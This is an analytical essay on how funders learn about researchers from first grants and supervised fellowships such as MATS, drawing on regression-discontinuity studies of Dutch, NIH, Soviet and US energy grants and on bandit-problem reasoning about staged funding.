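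| Stipend | $19,200 | $8,400 a month | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows |
| Afterwards | extension of 6 or 12 months | help with finding a job or starting an organisation | extension of up to 6 months |
| Later employment | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety | 129 alumni, some at the UK AI Security Institute and DeepMind |

Pivotal plans to lengthen its next fellowship to more than 15 weeks, according to a LessWrong post by tobias h. Nine weeks is very little time to finish a research project, so a longer fellowship should also make the results easier to interpret.

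Fellows in all three programmes meet their mentors about once a week. Over 12 weeks, a MATS mentor spends at least 12 hours with a fellow and usually exchanges many messages with them. The mentor can see how the fellow reacts when an experiment contradicts a favourite theory, and knows who had the idea that made the paper work. A grantmaker would see only the finished paper. Grantmakers also have very little time, and the guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund argued that they shouldn't spend long on most grants.

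The mentor's involvement changes what the project tests. At MATS, each group of fellows works within a mentor's research agenda. Mentors are more involved in the AI company Anthropic's fellowship. Anthropic says they pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. In the 400-project example, a failure lowers the chance that the researcher is good to 39%, or to 27% if the idea is certainly good. The fellowship is therefore a better test than an unsupervised grant of whether someone can carry out a project, but a less direct test of whether they can choose one. A laboratory hiring for an existing team may care mainly about execution, but a funder considering three years of independent research should care about both.

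A supervised fellowship has to be considerably more informative than a grant to be worth the extra money. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for the 2026 programmes. That is about twice the cost of the first grant in the worked example, which cost $20,000 and provided information worth $43,000. If both produced the same output, the fellowship's information would have to be worth $63,800 to justify its higher cost. It would be worth that much if 80% of exceptional people and 12% of ordinary people gave a good signal, compared with 70% and 20% for the grant. That seems achievable for an attentive mentor. The calculation leaves out what fellows learn, and the $40,800 may not fully cover mentors' time.

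Fellowships select so strictly that some fellows may hardly need testing. MATS accepts about 4% to 7% of applicants, and Pivotal about 3%. In the worked example, the information from a first grant is worth nothing once the prior is above about 29%. If a fellowship's selection puts fellows above that threshold, most of its value comes from training, and a laboratory might do just as well to hire some applicants directly. But MATS's application data suggest that selection is too noisy to be sure of this.

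### What an extension or a job offer adds

An extension to a MATS fellowship requires a mentor's endorsement, but it does little to distinguish one fellow from another, because most fellows get one. Recently, about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension got it, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* puts the share of all fellows who get one at over 80%. Pivotal accepted about 90% of extension applications.

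If 80% of fellows get an extension, getting one can raise a fellow's chance of being exceptional by at most a quarter. A 10% chance would rise to no more than 12.5%, even if every exceptional fellow got an extension. If 90% get one, it would rise to at most about 11%. Being turned down is more informative, though it may only mean that the project was unsuitable. A later funder would therefore learn much more from asking the mentor how the fellow compared with others they had supervised than from knowing that MATS had extended the fellowship.

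A job offer from the organisation that supervised someone is a more selective signal. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to join the company full-time. Anthropic hired them after watching them work. But the rate also depends on how many vacancies it had and how many fellows wanted to stay, so those who didn't join did not necessarily do badly. Over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship, which outsiders can judge for themselves.

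### What alumni figures leave out

The employment figures are impressive, but they don't show how accurately a fellowship identifies good researchers. A person can get a job in AI safety without being exceptional, and many of the fellows might have got one anyway.

To measure the fellowship's contribution, MATS would have to know what similar people did without it. Given the 75% figure, MATS raised the rate by 15 percentage points if 60% of the equally promising people it rejected now work in the field, but by 55 points if only 20% do. Researchers studying academic fellowships have dealt with this problem by comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed, and MATS could start with its 63 or so waitlisted applicants from summer 2026.

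Asking alumni is easier but less reliable. In the 2024 survey *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 8% of respondents said MATS had not contributed to their progress through hiring rounds, about 49% said it had improved their skills, and 38% said it had given them career capital that others could easily recognise. That last figure is some evidence that employers use the fellowship as a signal. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and has said that the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is in a good position to know, but people are often wrong about what they would otherwise have done. Alumni who think a programme changed their lives are also more likely to answer its surveys.

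Only 46% of alumni, 72 people, completed that survey. Of these, 68% had published something on AI alignment during or since the fellowship, often a blog post. The share among all alumni would be 31% if no non-respondents had published, and 85% if all of them had. In its 2026 analysis, MATS warns that a later alumni survey also over-represents successful and engaged people.

Mentors' ratings can help a funder compare two fellows who had the same mentor, but they are much less useful for comparing fellows from different years. The post *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the share of applicants MATS accepted fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability have consistently risen. But the 2026 analysis found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts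 it compared. Fellows may have stopped improving, or mentors may have raised their expectations as fellows got better.

### Has AI made the signals weaker?

Written applications have probably lost some of their value as evidence about the applicant. A careful, specific application used to take effort, and people who knew the subject could write one more easily. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the effect on Freelancer.com when large language models made such applications easy to write. Employers had paid a premium for applications tailored to the job, but the premium disappeared after AI writing tools arrived, according to Stehlík's (2025) summary in *Making talk cheap*. Employers on the site need a way to choose quickly, since they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes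 Job Applications?*

The loss may be greatest for readers who can't tell how much help an applicant had. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to an AI tool on the same site made cover letters more closely tailored, especially for people who had written badly before, and brought applicants more callbacks. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI also helped weaker applicants most, but it didn't bring more interview invitations, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. Both studies suggest that a polished letter is now weaker evidence of the writer's own skill.

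AI-written text is common in applications for research fellowships too. In *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, MATS reports running its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. On the question that most people answered, mentors later ranked 5.1% of applicants with flagged answers and 9.7% of those with answers that looked human. MATS can't tell whether reviewers marked down AI text or whether weaker applicants were more likely to use it. Pangram also makes mistakes, and it may flag people who used AI only to correct their English. For winter 2027, MATS has banned AI-written applications except where a form or test allows them.

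Work tests are also vulnerable to cheating with AI. Nearly 400 applicants took a test of research taste in which they evaluated a hypothetical project. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those in the top tier but only 12% of those in the bottom one. The 24 people MATS labelled as having cheated with AI averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Mentors ranked only three of them, but the mentors had been told about the cheating. Anyone who cheated without getting caught could be in the top tier.

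There is less evidence about the finished work, and Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison of open-source contributors before and after AI tools arrived was inconclusive. In the worked example, a first grant is no longer worth its cost if the false-positive rate rises from 20% to 41%, and AI could easily cause that increase by helping ordinary grantees write convincing papers. If AI also raises the share of exceptional grantees who give a good signal from 70% to 90%, the grant remains worth its cost up to a false-positive rate of about 56%. A funder can also set a higher standard than it would have in 2022, so that a paper that would have been a good signal then no longer counts as one.

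Help from AI doesn't make a result misleading if the grantee will have the same help in later projects. In that case, the funder wants to know how well the person works with these tools, and a test without them may measure a skill that no longer matters. Evidence about the person's choices is still useful. A grantee who used AI to run forty experiments should still be able to explain which ones were worth running and why they stopped believing the first result. A mentor hears those explanations every week, and a grantmaker could learn some of this from a half-hour call at the end of the grant.

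## Whether early funding finds talent or creates it

Suppose a fund makes 100 first grants and rejects 100 other applicants. Five years later, 40 of the grantees have research jobs, compared with 15 of the rejected applicants. The fund may have picked people who would have done well anyway, which is a *selection effect*. Or the money, the free time and the extra line on the CV may have got them the jobs, which is a *treatment effect*. If 30 of the grantees would have found research jobs without the grant, selection accounts for 15 points of the 25-point gap and treatment for the other 10. But the fund cannot observe that 30, just as MATS cannot observe what its alumni would have done without the fellowship.

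If selection explained the whole gap, the fund would be a good judge of people, but its grants would not have got anyone a job. If the grants caused the whole gap, choosing recipients at random would have done just as much good.

Treatment effects can also build on each other. An early award may bring recognition, which brings better opportunities and then more awards. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* compares it to compound interest. Pallais could rule out selection on oDesk because she hired at random, but grantmakers hardly ever choose at random.

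### Comparing people on either side of a funding line

Many large funders score their applications and fund them in order until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly the same scores, but only those above it get grants. If the two groups are equally able on average, any later difference between them comes from the grant. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*. They plot an outcome, such as later funding, against the applicants' scores. A steady rise shows that reviewers gave better scores to people who later did better, while a jump at the cutoff shows the effect of winning.

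The method works only if applicants cannot control which side of the funding cutoff they fall on, and it is most convincing when luck decides. Luck seems to matter a great deal. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian analysis that simulated different draws of reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% missed out in some of the simulated draws.

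A cut-off comparison measures a grant's effect only on applicants near the cut-off. A grant may do much less for an outstanding applicant whom another funder would have supported.

### Dutch researchers who just won or just missed

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. They found that 26% of those who narrowly won it later received a mid-career grant of up to €800,000, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed. Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in research funding after four years and €180,000 more after eight. By 2018, 28% of them were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

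The winners did not get ahead by doing measurably better research. Bol and his colleagues found no jump at the funding cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two.

Ruesink and Non (2019) published counts from the same data in *Geen bewijs voor selectiebias bij Vidi-toekenning na correctie voor zelfselectie*. The percentages below come from those counts, in which the narrow winners' success rate was 25%.

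| Rank in the early-career competition | Applicants | Later applied for the mid-career grant | Won it | Success rate of those who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 places below the line | 137 | 31% | 12% | 40% |
| 3 or 4 below | 203 | 39% | 11% | 28% |
| 1 or 2 below | 249 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 or 2 above | 241 | 59% | 25% | 43% |
| 3 or 4 above | 239 | 62% | 22% | 36% |
| 5 or 6 above | 186 | 69% | 27% | 39% |

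In the table, 25% of the winners and 11% of the losers later won the larger grant. The jump at the funding cutoff is 15 percentage points, as large as the whole gap, and better-ranked people on the same side of the cutoff did no better than worse-ranked ones. Within this range, the reviewers' ranking was almost no help in predicting who would win later, so the gap does not prove that the funder can spot talent.

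The reviewers could apparently tell strong applicants from weak ones but could not rank those in the middle, much as MATS found with its finalists. The best-ranked applicants later received €450,000 more in funding than the worst-ranked, and the jump at the funding line accounts for only 40% of that gap. Better-ranked applicants also had stronger publication records before and after the competition.

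Part of the jump arose because narrow losers were less likely to compete again. Ruesink and Non compared only the people who applied for the mid-career grant and found that their success rates varied widely from rank to rank. They concluded that the losers' failure to apply was the main cause of the gap and perhaps the only one. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2019) replied in *Winnaarseffect bij NWO niet alleen verklaard door aanvragen* that the winners and losers who chose to apply are no longer comparable. Losers may try again only with a strong idea or CV, while winners may try with a mediocre one.

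The reply is convincing. If the losers who applied again were the stronger group, they should have won more often than the winners, but they won 25% of the time, compared with 43% for the winners. The losers' lower application rate still matters. If the narrow losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, 15% of them would have won the larger grant instead of 10%, closing a third of the gap between the two groups. If the extra applicants had succeeded as often as the winners did, just over half the gap would have closed.

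Winning one grant helps people win the next, so follow-on funding is a doubtful measure of how well a funder chose. David Lang plans to compare his science angels by how much follow-on funding their grantees attract, which partly avoids this problem because everyone in the comparison has received a grant. The comparison could still mislead him if other funders give more weight to a senior angel's name than to a junior angel's.

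The Dutch results also show that a grant can greatly help its recipient without much benefit to the world. The mid-career programme had a limited budget, so each grant to a narrow winner probably meant that another applicant went without. Unless the winners used the money better, most of their €180,000 lead only shifted research funding from one person to another.

### Near-misses who later did better

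Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the NIH's standard research grant, worth about $1.3 million over five years. They compared 561 narrow winners with 623 applicants who narrowly missed. The two groups looked alike beforehand on all 11 characteristics they measured, including publications, citations and the reputation of the applicants' institutions.

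Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. But those who stayed did better than the winners. They published about as many papers as the winners did, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

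Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-misses did better only because failure had driven out the weaker people among them. They removed winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall to raise the remaining winners' average as much as possible. The near-misses still did better. As far as the team could tell, the winners had not become complacent either. A third group, who had scored well above the funding line and had better records than the near-misses beforehand, did only about as well as the near-misses afterwards.

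Wang and colleagues conclude that failure itself probably improved some people's work, but they could not find out how, since changes of topic, collaborators or institution did not explain the gap. The evidence for a causal effect is fairly weak, because their main cut-off estimates only just reach statistical significance and the difference in highly cited papers per person was no longer significant after they removed the weaker winners.

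The losses and gains roughly cancel out. If about 11% of the near-misses left because of the rejection and published nothing important afterwards, the group's 16.1% falls to about 14% when everyone who started is counted, close to the winners' 13.3%.

A funder has no reason to count a narrow miss elsewhere against an applicant, and persistence afterward may even be a good sign. But many of these NIH applicants had university posts and could apply again after a rejection. Those who narrowly missed a grant received, on average, only $290,000 less from the NIH over the next five years than the winners, presumably because many won a later grant. A newcomer without a job or a laboratory may have to give up research after one rejection, however talented they are.

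### How much extra research a grant produces

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used every application for the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000 and found that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Comparing applicants just above and below the funding cut-off gave a similar estimate to an ordinary regression, so unmeasured differences between funded and unfunded applicants probably didn't bias the regression much in this case. The fellowships also kept people in the field. A study summarised in NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018) found that they increased the number of postdoctoral researchers who later received an NIH grant.

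A much smaller grant had a far larger effect after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) studied a programme funded by the financier George Soros that gave grants to more than 28,000 scientists. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the eligibility line, kept more of them in science, and had lasting effects.

An earlier version, Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), explains the comparison. The grants were worth $500, about a year's salary at the time, and went to applicants with at least three articles in approved journals since 1988. A physicist with two such articles from 1992 and a third from 1988 was therefore eligible, while one whose third article was from 1987 was not. Crossing the line raised a scientist's chance of receiving a grant by only 15 percentage points, because many eligible people did not apply, and raised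 publications in 1994–97 by about 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives about 2.7 extra publications for each scientist who received a grant because of the rule. The division magnifies any error in the 0.4 nearly sevenfold, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Ganguli attributes the large effect to the lack of other money. Soviet scientists in 1993 had few alternatives, whereas an American scientist who loses one competition can usually enter another. In the earlier version, the grants did most to keep people in science outside Moscow, where other jobs and funding were scarcest. This is encouraging for funders of first grants, since many of their applicants have nowhere else to apply. But the scientists near the cutoff had been publishing for about 17 years and already knew how to do research. A beginner given six months' pay would spend some of that time learning how,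 and may produce fewer papers.

Newer evidence from Britain looks more like the Dutch results. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied 814 people who reached the final stage of early-career competitions at the Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, half of whom won. The researchers weighted the applicants so that winners and losers matched on average in age, earlier publications, previous funding and other recorded characteristics, rather than using a cut-off. Winners later brought in more research money but did not publish more or receive more citations.

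Weighting cannot correct for qualities that the board noticed but the data omit, such as an unusually good proposal. If the winners were better in these ways, the study would overstate the award's effect. The finding of no gain in output is therefore more convincing than the finding of a gain in funding.

Women who won received more citations than women who lost, while men showed no such difference. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that mentoring and protected time may explain this, since 14 of the 24 women they interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award. The difference between the sexes is only borderline significant, though, on a rough calculation from their figures.

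A poorly chosen comparison group can also make a selection effect look like an effect of funding. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that winners of Russian grants in medicine improved no more than rejected applicants. Combining those results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect. The paper attributes this effect to young scientists who were already publishing a lot and would have published more even without a grant.

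To reduce this problem, *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) compares education researchers who had won an NSF award with others who would win their first one later, so everyone in the comparison was eventually good enough to win. The earlier winners may still have been readier, and according to the paper, its estimates are associations that may not be causal.

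### How a treatment effect changes the test

If a grant makes people more successful, it is worth more to them, but their success is weaker evidence of how good they were to begin with. In the worked example, 70% of exceptional people and 20% of ordinary people give a good signal. Suppose the funder judges grantees by something the grant's reputation can help them get, such as a prize or an invitation to speak. If that reputation turns 30% of bad signals into good ones, 79% of exceptional people and 44% of ordinary people will give a good signal. A good signal then raises the chance that someone is exceptional from 10% to only 17%, instead of 28%, and the value of the test falls from $43,000 to $19,600. If half of the bad signals become good, the test is worth only $4,000 and no longer covers the grant's net cost of $15,000.

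The result changes considerably if the grant makes people better at research. Suppose it turns 5% of ordinary grantees into exceptional researchers, who then give good signals as often as those who were already exceptional. Of every 1,000 grantees, 145 would then be exceptional instead of 100. A good signal would raise the chance that a person is exceptional to 37%, and the gain from each first grant, before subtracting its net cost, would rise to about $76,000. A follow-on funder does not need to care whether someone was exceptional all along or became so during the grant. But a fund would be wrong to treat its successes as proof that it is good at finding talent, since almost a third of its exceptional grantees would have become exceptional because of the grant.

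Money and free time can also improve results temporarily. A grantee who did well with six months free of teaching may do worse in a job with a full teaching load. The earlier result is a good guide to later performance only if the next grant or job offers similar conditions.

A grant can also attract follow-on funding by producing information, which is a better reason than reputation. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022), a review of research on grants, discusses a study of small firms that applied for research awards from the US Department of Energy. Early-stage awards roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital, probably because firms used the money to build prototypes that showed investors whether the technology worked. If so, the awards had a treatment effect on funding through the information they produced, which is what a funder hopes for from a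 first grant.

A funder can tell the two explanations apart by looking at grantees whose projects went badly. If other funders respond to information, they should support the grantees with good results and pass over most of the rest. If they are impressed by the grant's name, grantees with poor results should also find it easier to raise money than similar people who never won. The Dutch winners raised more money afterwards without any measurable improvement in their research, which fits the second explanation better. Their first grant may also have given them time to write better proposals, as Bol and colleagues acknowledge.

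### Keeping track of rejected applicants

Most funders know what became of the people they funded but very little about the people they turned down. They need to know both to tell how good their judgement is. Rejected applicants are especially useful for this because none of them received the grant. If those with high application scores later do better than those with low scores, the grant cannot be the reason.

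Haining Wang made this kind of comparison with 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang wanted to test the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Some early-stage funders similarly look for a champion. Wang compared the later citations of the rejected papers that each selection rule would have chosen. Choosing the papers with the best average scores beat choosing those with one unusually keen reviewer by 7.75 percentile points, when each rule could select a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted. Looking for a keen reviewer did about as well as a lottery.

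Wang's result counts against champions, though perhaps not decisively. Wang measured average citation percentiles, but funders who look for a champion mainly hope for a few enormous successes. A reviewer who gives a high score may also be less committed than one who has to use their only golden ticket. Finished papers are also easier to judge than research plans.

A funder can also support some people who fall below its usual cutoff and see how they do. Wang describes how extra government money let one NIH institute fund 165 projects it would otherwise have rejected. The citation impact per dollar of these projects was not detectably different from that of 458 projects that had met the usual standard.

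A fund making small grants could cheaply follow its near-misses by recording which decisions were close and looking up those applicants a few years later. Reliably detecting a gap as large as the Dutch one (25% against 10%) takes about 100 people on each side of the line. A fund with ten close decisions a year on each side would need a decade to reach that number, so several funds would do better to pool their records.

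Funders would also need to record why they rejected each applicant. If a rejected applicant later does excellent work, the rejection may have been a mistake. But if the fund rejected them because it expected a university to support them, and one did, the fund was right to save its money. One famous case proves little either way, since even the first grant in the worked example misses 30% of exceptional people.

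### Harm to people who lose support

Rejected applicants also matter for their own sake. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), by a committee of early-career scientists at the American Geophysical Union, argues that when people leave at this stage, the damage goes beyond their own careers. It also reports that disruptions to federal funding have made early-career researchers in other fields worry about having to leave. A rejection does more harm when applicants have fewer alternatives, just as a grant did more good for Soviet scientists who had none.

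The Dutch losers applied less often afterward, but not because they had left academia or moved abroad. Bol and colleagues suggest telling applicants how close they came, so that someone who missed by one place does not conclude that trying again is hopeless. Ruesink and Non point out that committees would then have to spend more time ranking people they intended to reject, and suggest a lottery among middling applications, since people who know they lost by chance may be less discouraged.

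These comparisons cannot establish how much of the gap comes from harm to the applicants who lost. Winning may have encouraged the winners to apply again as much as losing discouraged the others. If nobody had received an early-career grant, perhaps half of each group would have applied for the mid-career one.

Even a little time per applicant adds up when a programme rejects nearly everyone. If each of the roughly 4,000 applications to Helium Grants took an hour to write, and an hour of the applicant's time was worth $10, the applicants put in time worth about $40,000, as much as the programme gave out.

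People who win a first grant can also suffer when it ends. One chemist wrote to Soros that $500 would offer "a possibility to survive at least during a year in science". Soros intended the money as a stopgap until others took over, but about three years after founding the programme he was cutting it back sharply. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that other donors had not followed with more permanent grants. Ganguli's finding of lasting effects suggests that the help was still worthwhile on average, but many recipients may only have left science a year or two later than they otherwise would have.

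A newcomer who leaves a secure job for a first grant can end up worse off than those scientists. In the worked example, 750 of every 1,000 grantees give a bad signal and receive no follow-on funding. If each lost $20,000 by taking the grant, the programme's total gain would fall from $28 million to $13 million. The funder could avoid some of that loss by telling applicants, before they resign, how few grantees get further support, or by paying grantees for two more months while they look for work. At the rate of a $20,000 grant for six months, the extra pay would cost about $5 million for all 750.

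## How funders act on what a first grant shows

In the worked example, 250 of every 1,000 first grants end with a good signal, and the gain depends on what someone does next. Under *staged funding*, the funder plans from the start to make a small award, look at the result, and then renew the grant, make a larger one or stop.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, give an example in which staging makes a losing project worth attempting. The project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose an investor can first run a test that comes out well one time in ten. A good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%, which makes it worth $890 more than it costs. The investor should therefore pay up to $89 for the test, provided they will give up after a bad result.

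Many organisations find it hard to stop failing projects. Kerr and colleagues point out that managers in large companies often continue them, partly to protect their own careers, and that organisations which cannot stop projects tend to choose less experimental ones. Venture capital firms often bring in a new investor at each round, so that someone with no stake in the earlier decision assesses the company. A grant-maker could easily do something similar by giving each renewal request to a manager who did not approve the first grant.

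### Why renewals need a different bar

In the worked example, a first grant provides information worth $43,000, but a second grant of the same kind after a good signal would provide only $2,400 worth. The second grant would cost $20,000, so the grantee's work would have to be worth at least $17,600 to justify it. A funder can therefore take a chance on a weak-looking project once, but should expect a much stronger project from the same person the second time.

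The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund followed roughly this rule. In their 2020 question-and-answer session, Adam Gleave said the fund was happy to renew a grant if the person was making strong progress and independent work was still their best option, but that the bar for renewals tended to be higher than for first grants. The fund knowingly backed projects that would probably fail, and it did not want to keep paying for those that had clearly failed. It had just renewed grants to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and Joe Collman, an independent researcher, both of whom it had first funded in 2019.

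Gleave expected most grants to end without a renewal, since many paid for a single project or a career change. He also thought most people do better work inside an organisation. A grantee who takes a job and never applies again may therefore be one of the fund's successes.

This makes it harder for a fund to learn from its own record. In 2019 Oliver Habryka explained that the managers had no time for regular follow-ups, so he planned to evaluate past grants when grantees reapplied. He expected many to do so, and thought he would judge their work more carefully with a real decision at stake. This is an efficient way to decide on renewals, because the fund reviews past work only when it has a decision to make. But the fund learns little about people who never reapply, including those who found good jobs and those who gave up. It needs to know about both groups to choose first grants better,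 and that takes a separate effort, such as the 2021 review of the fund's grantees.

Larger grants also need closer scrutiny than small ones. Habryka said in 2020 that the fund's quick evaluations suited small projects, but that the fund could not judge an organisation well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. He was trying to get better at predicting which projects other funders would support in the long run, and to help those projects reach that point. Gleave was more hopeful that the fund could make larger grants itself, perhaps with separate teams for small and large grants.

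### Choosing between a newcomer and someone known

A funder with money for one more grant may have to choose between a researcher whose work it knows and a newcomer who might be better. Mathematicians call this a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

In *Lecture 5*, Goel and Goodman (2009) compare a slot machine that has ten wins and ten losses with another that has one win and two losses. The second looks worse, with an estimated one-in-three chance of paying out. But one more win would raise that estimate to a half, while another win on the first machine would barely change its estimate. A gambler who plans to play for a thousand days should try the second machine for a few of them, and can go back to the first if the second keeps losing.

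In the 1970s John Gittins found a simple way to work out exactly how long to experiment in a broad class of these problems, even though each play changes what the gambler knows and therefore every later choice. Each option gets a score, now called the *Gittins index*, and the gambler always picks the option with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the score as the guaranteed reward that would make the gambler indifferent between accepting it and trying the uncertain option. The gambler can calculate each option's index without looking at the others.

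One of their examples applies equally well to researchers. Suppose a funder can support only one person in the long term. A known researcher would produce work worth 10 units. A newcomer has a one-in-five chance of producing work worth 18 units and would otherwise produce nothing, for an average of 3.6. A trial costs 1 unit and shows for certain whether the newcomer would produce the valuable work.

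If the funder runs the trial, it supports the newcomer one time in five and the known researcher the rest of the time. The expected result is 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 10.6, which beats the 10 units it would get without a trial. The newcomer's index is the value *g* at which the trial only just pays for itself:

0.2 × (18 − *g*) = 1, so *g* = 13

The newcomer therefore ranks above the known researcher, even though the newcomer's average is about a third as high. The funder should skip the trial only if the known researcher's work is worth more than 13.

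The index can also rank two newcomers. Suppose a second newcomer has an even chance of producing 14 or nothing, and a trial again costs 1. This newcomer has a higher average than the first, 7, but a lower index, 12, so the funder should try the first newcomer first. With both trials available, that order is worth 11.4 units and the reverse order 11.3. If the funder could afford only one trial, it should choose the second newcomer, for an expected result of 11 instead of 10.6. The first newcomer is a long shot, which is a better choice when the funder can try someone else after a failure.

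All this assumes that the known researcher waits while the funder runs its trials. If the chance that they will take another job in the meantime is more than about 7.5%, the funder in the first case should support them straight away. Real funders also make many grants at once, and may learn something about one graduate of a programme by funding another. Scully and Terenin acknowledge that the index is optimal only for a limited set of problems, though rules based on it often do well outside that set. A grant-maker will rarely have good enough numbers to calculate an index, but it can still usefully ask how good a newcomer might turn out to be and how easily it could go back to its second choice.

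### What NSF's exploratory grants led to

David Lang based much of his case for science angels on a study of NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research. In that study, *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013), Wagner and Alexander concluded that more than 10% of the programme's grants led to transformative results, and compared this with the roughly 3% that the US National Academies had suggested for research projects in general.

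Lang writes in *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* that Wagner and Alexander defined success rigorously, but their definition is loose. At one point they describe success as creating new fields of inquiry. If a tenth of the 4,972 grants had done that, NSF would have founded about 500 fields in 16 years for $284 million, which is hard to believe. Wagner and Alexander relied on citations, interviews and a survey that 80% of more than 4,000 grantees answered. The cases they describe in detail are ones that grantees or NSF officers had picked out as important. They had expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones, so the 10% they found matches their expectation if it measures significant outcomes and is ten times higher if it measures spectacular ones. They also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the results would have happened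 without the grants.

The individual cases still illustrate staged funding well. One biologist suspected that gene activity in honeybees' brains affected their behavior. He did not submit a full proposal, because no theory supported the idea and other scientists did not consider the honeybee a suitable animal for genomic research. A small grant let him test the idea and learn the methods he needed. The results brought further funding, and the work became one of the foundations of a field called sociogenomics.

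Two-thirds of the grantees who answered the survey had used their results as the basis for a regular NSF proposal, or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had received an award and another 9% were still waiting for a decision. By comparison, at most about one in four ordinary NSF proposals succeeded in 2005. Part of the difference must be selection, since people whose projects had failed had less reason to apply. Several of the most successful grantees were established scientists moving into a new subject, so the programme is better evidence about testing ideas than about finding unknown people.

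NSF staff could have made many more of these grants. The rules let them spend up to 5% of their budgets on the programme, but an internal review in 2001 found that it accounted for only about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget. Wagner and Alexander suspected that NSF did not reward officers for taking risks. They also argued that a success rate above 10% was too high for a programme meant to back long shots, and that officers should have funded more projects that would probably fail. That argument depends on the doubtful 10% figure, but the low spending does suggest that officers passed over many ideas they could have tested. NSF's director urged officers to spend up to 5% on the two programmes that later replaced this one, but Lang reports that their combined share stayed below 3% even in 2020, when the pandemic created much urgent work, and has since declined. According to NSF's *Funding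 Information*, the agency has no specific budget target for research that might prove transformative.

### Small and large awards for energy companies

The US Department of Energy's awards to small companies, mentioned earlier for their effect on venture capital, come in two formal stages, and the records allow a much better comparison. In 2013, companies could apply for a Phase 1 award of up to $150,000 to show in about nine months that an idea might work. The winners could then apply for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million over two years. Sabrina Howell compared companies just above and just below the funding line. Officials rank the applicants without knowing where that line will fall. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners.

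The small awards had large effects. The near-doubling in a company's chance of later getting venture capital was a rise from 10% to 19%, according to an early version of the study, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report covering more than 4,500 companies, adds these figures:

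| | Phase 1, up to $150,000 | Phase 2, up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by citations | up about 250%, from an average of 12 | doubled, from an average of 20 |
| Employees | up 19% | no significant effect |
| Revenue | up 15% | no significant effect |
| Wages | up 11% | no significant effect |

On these figures, a dollar of Phase 1 money produced roughly ten times as many citation-weighted patents as a dollar of Phase 2 money. The Phase 2 estimates are less reliable because each competition had too few applicants for Howell to control for their ranks. But if the winners were better companies to begin with, the estimates would overstate Phase 2's effect.

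One reason for the difference is that many of the most promising companies never applied for Phase 2. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not apply, and that companies with venture capital were especially likely not to. The rules barred a company from Phase 2 if it had changed its business strategy or if investors owned more than half of it. A company therefore became ineligible if it changed direction because of what it learned from its first award, or if it impressed investors enough that they bought most of it.

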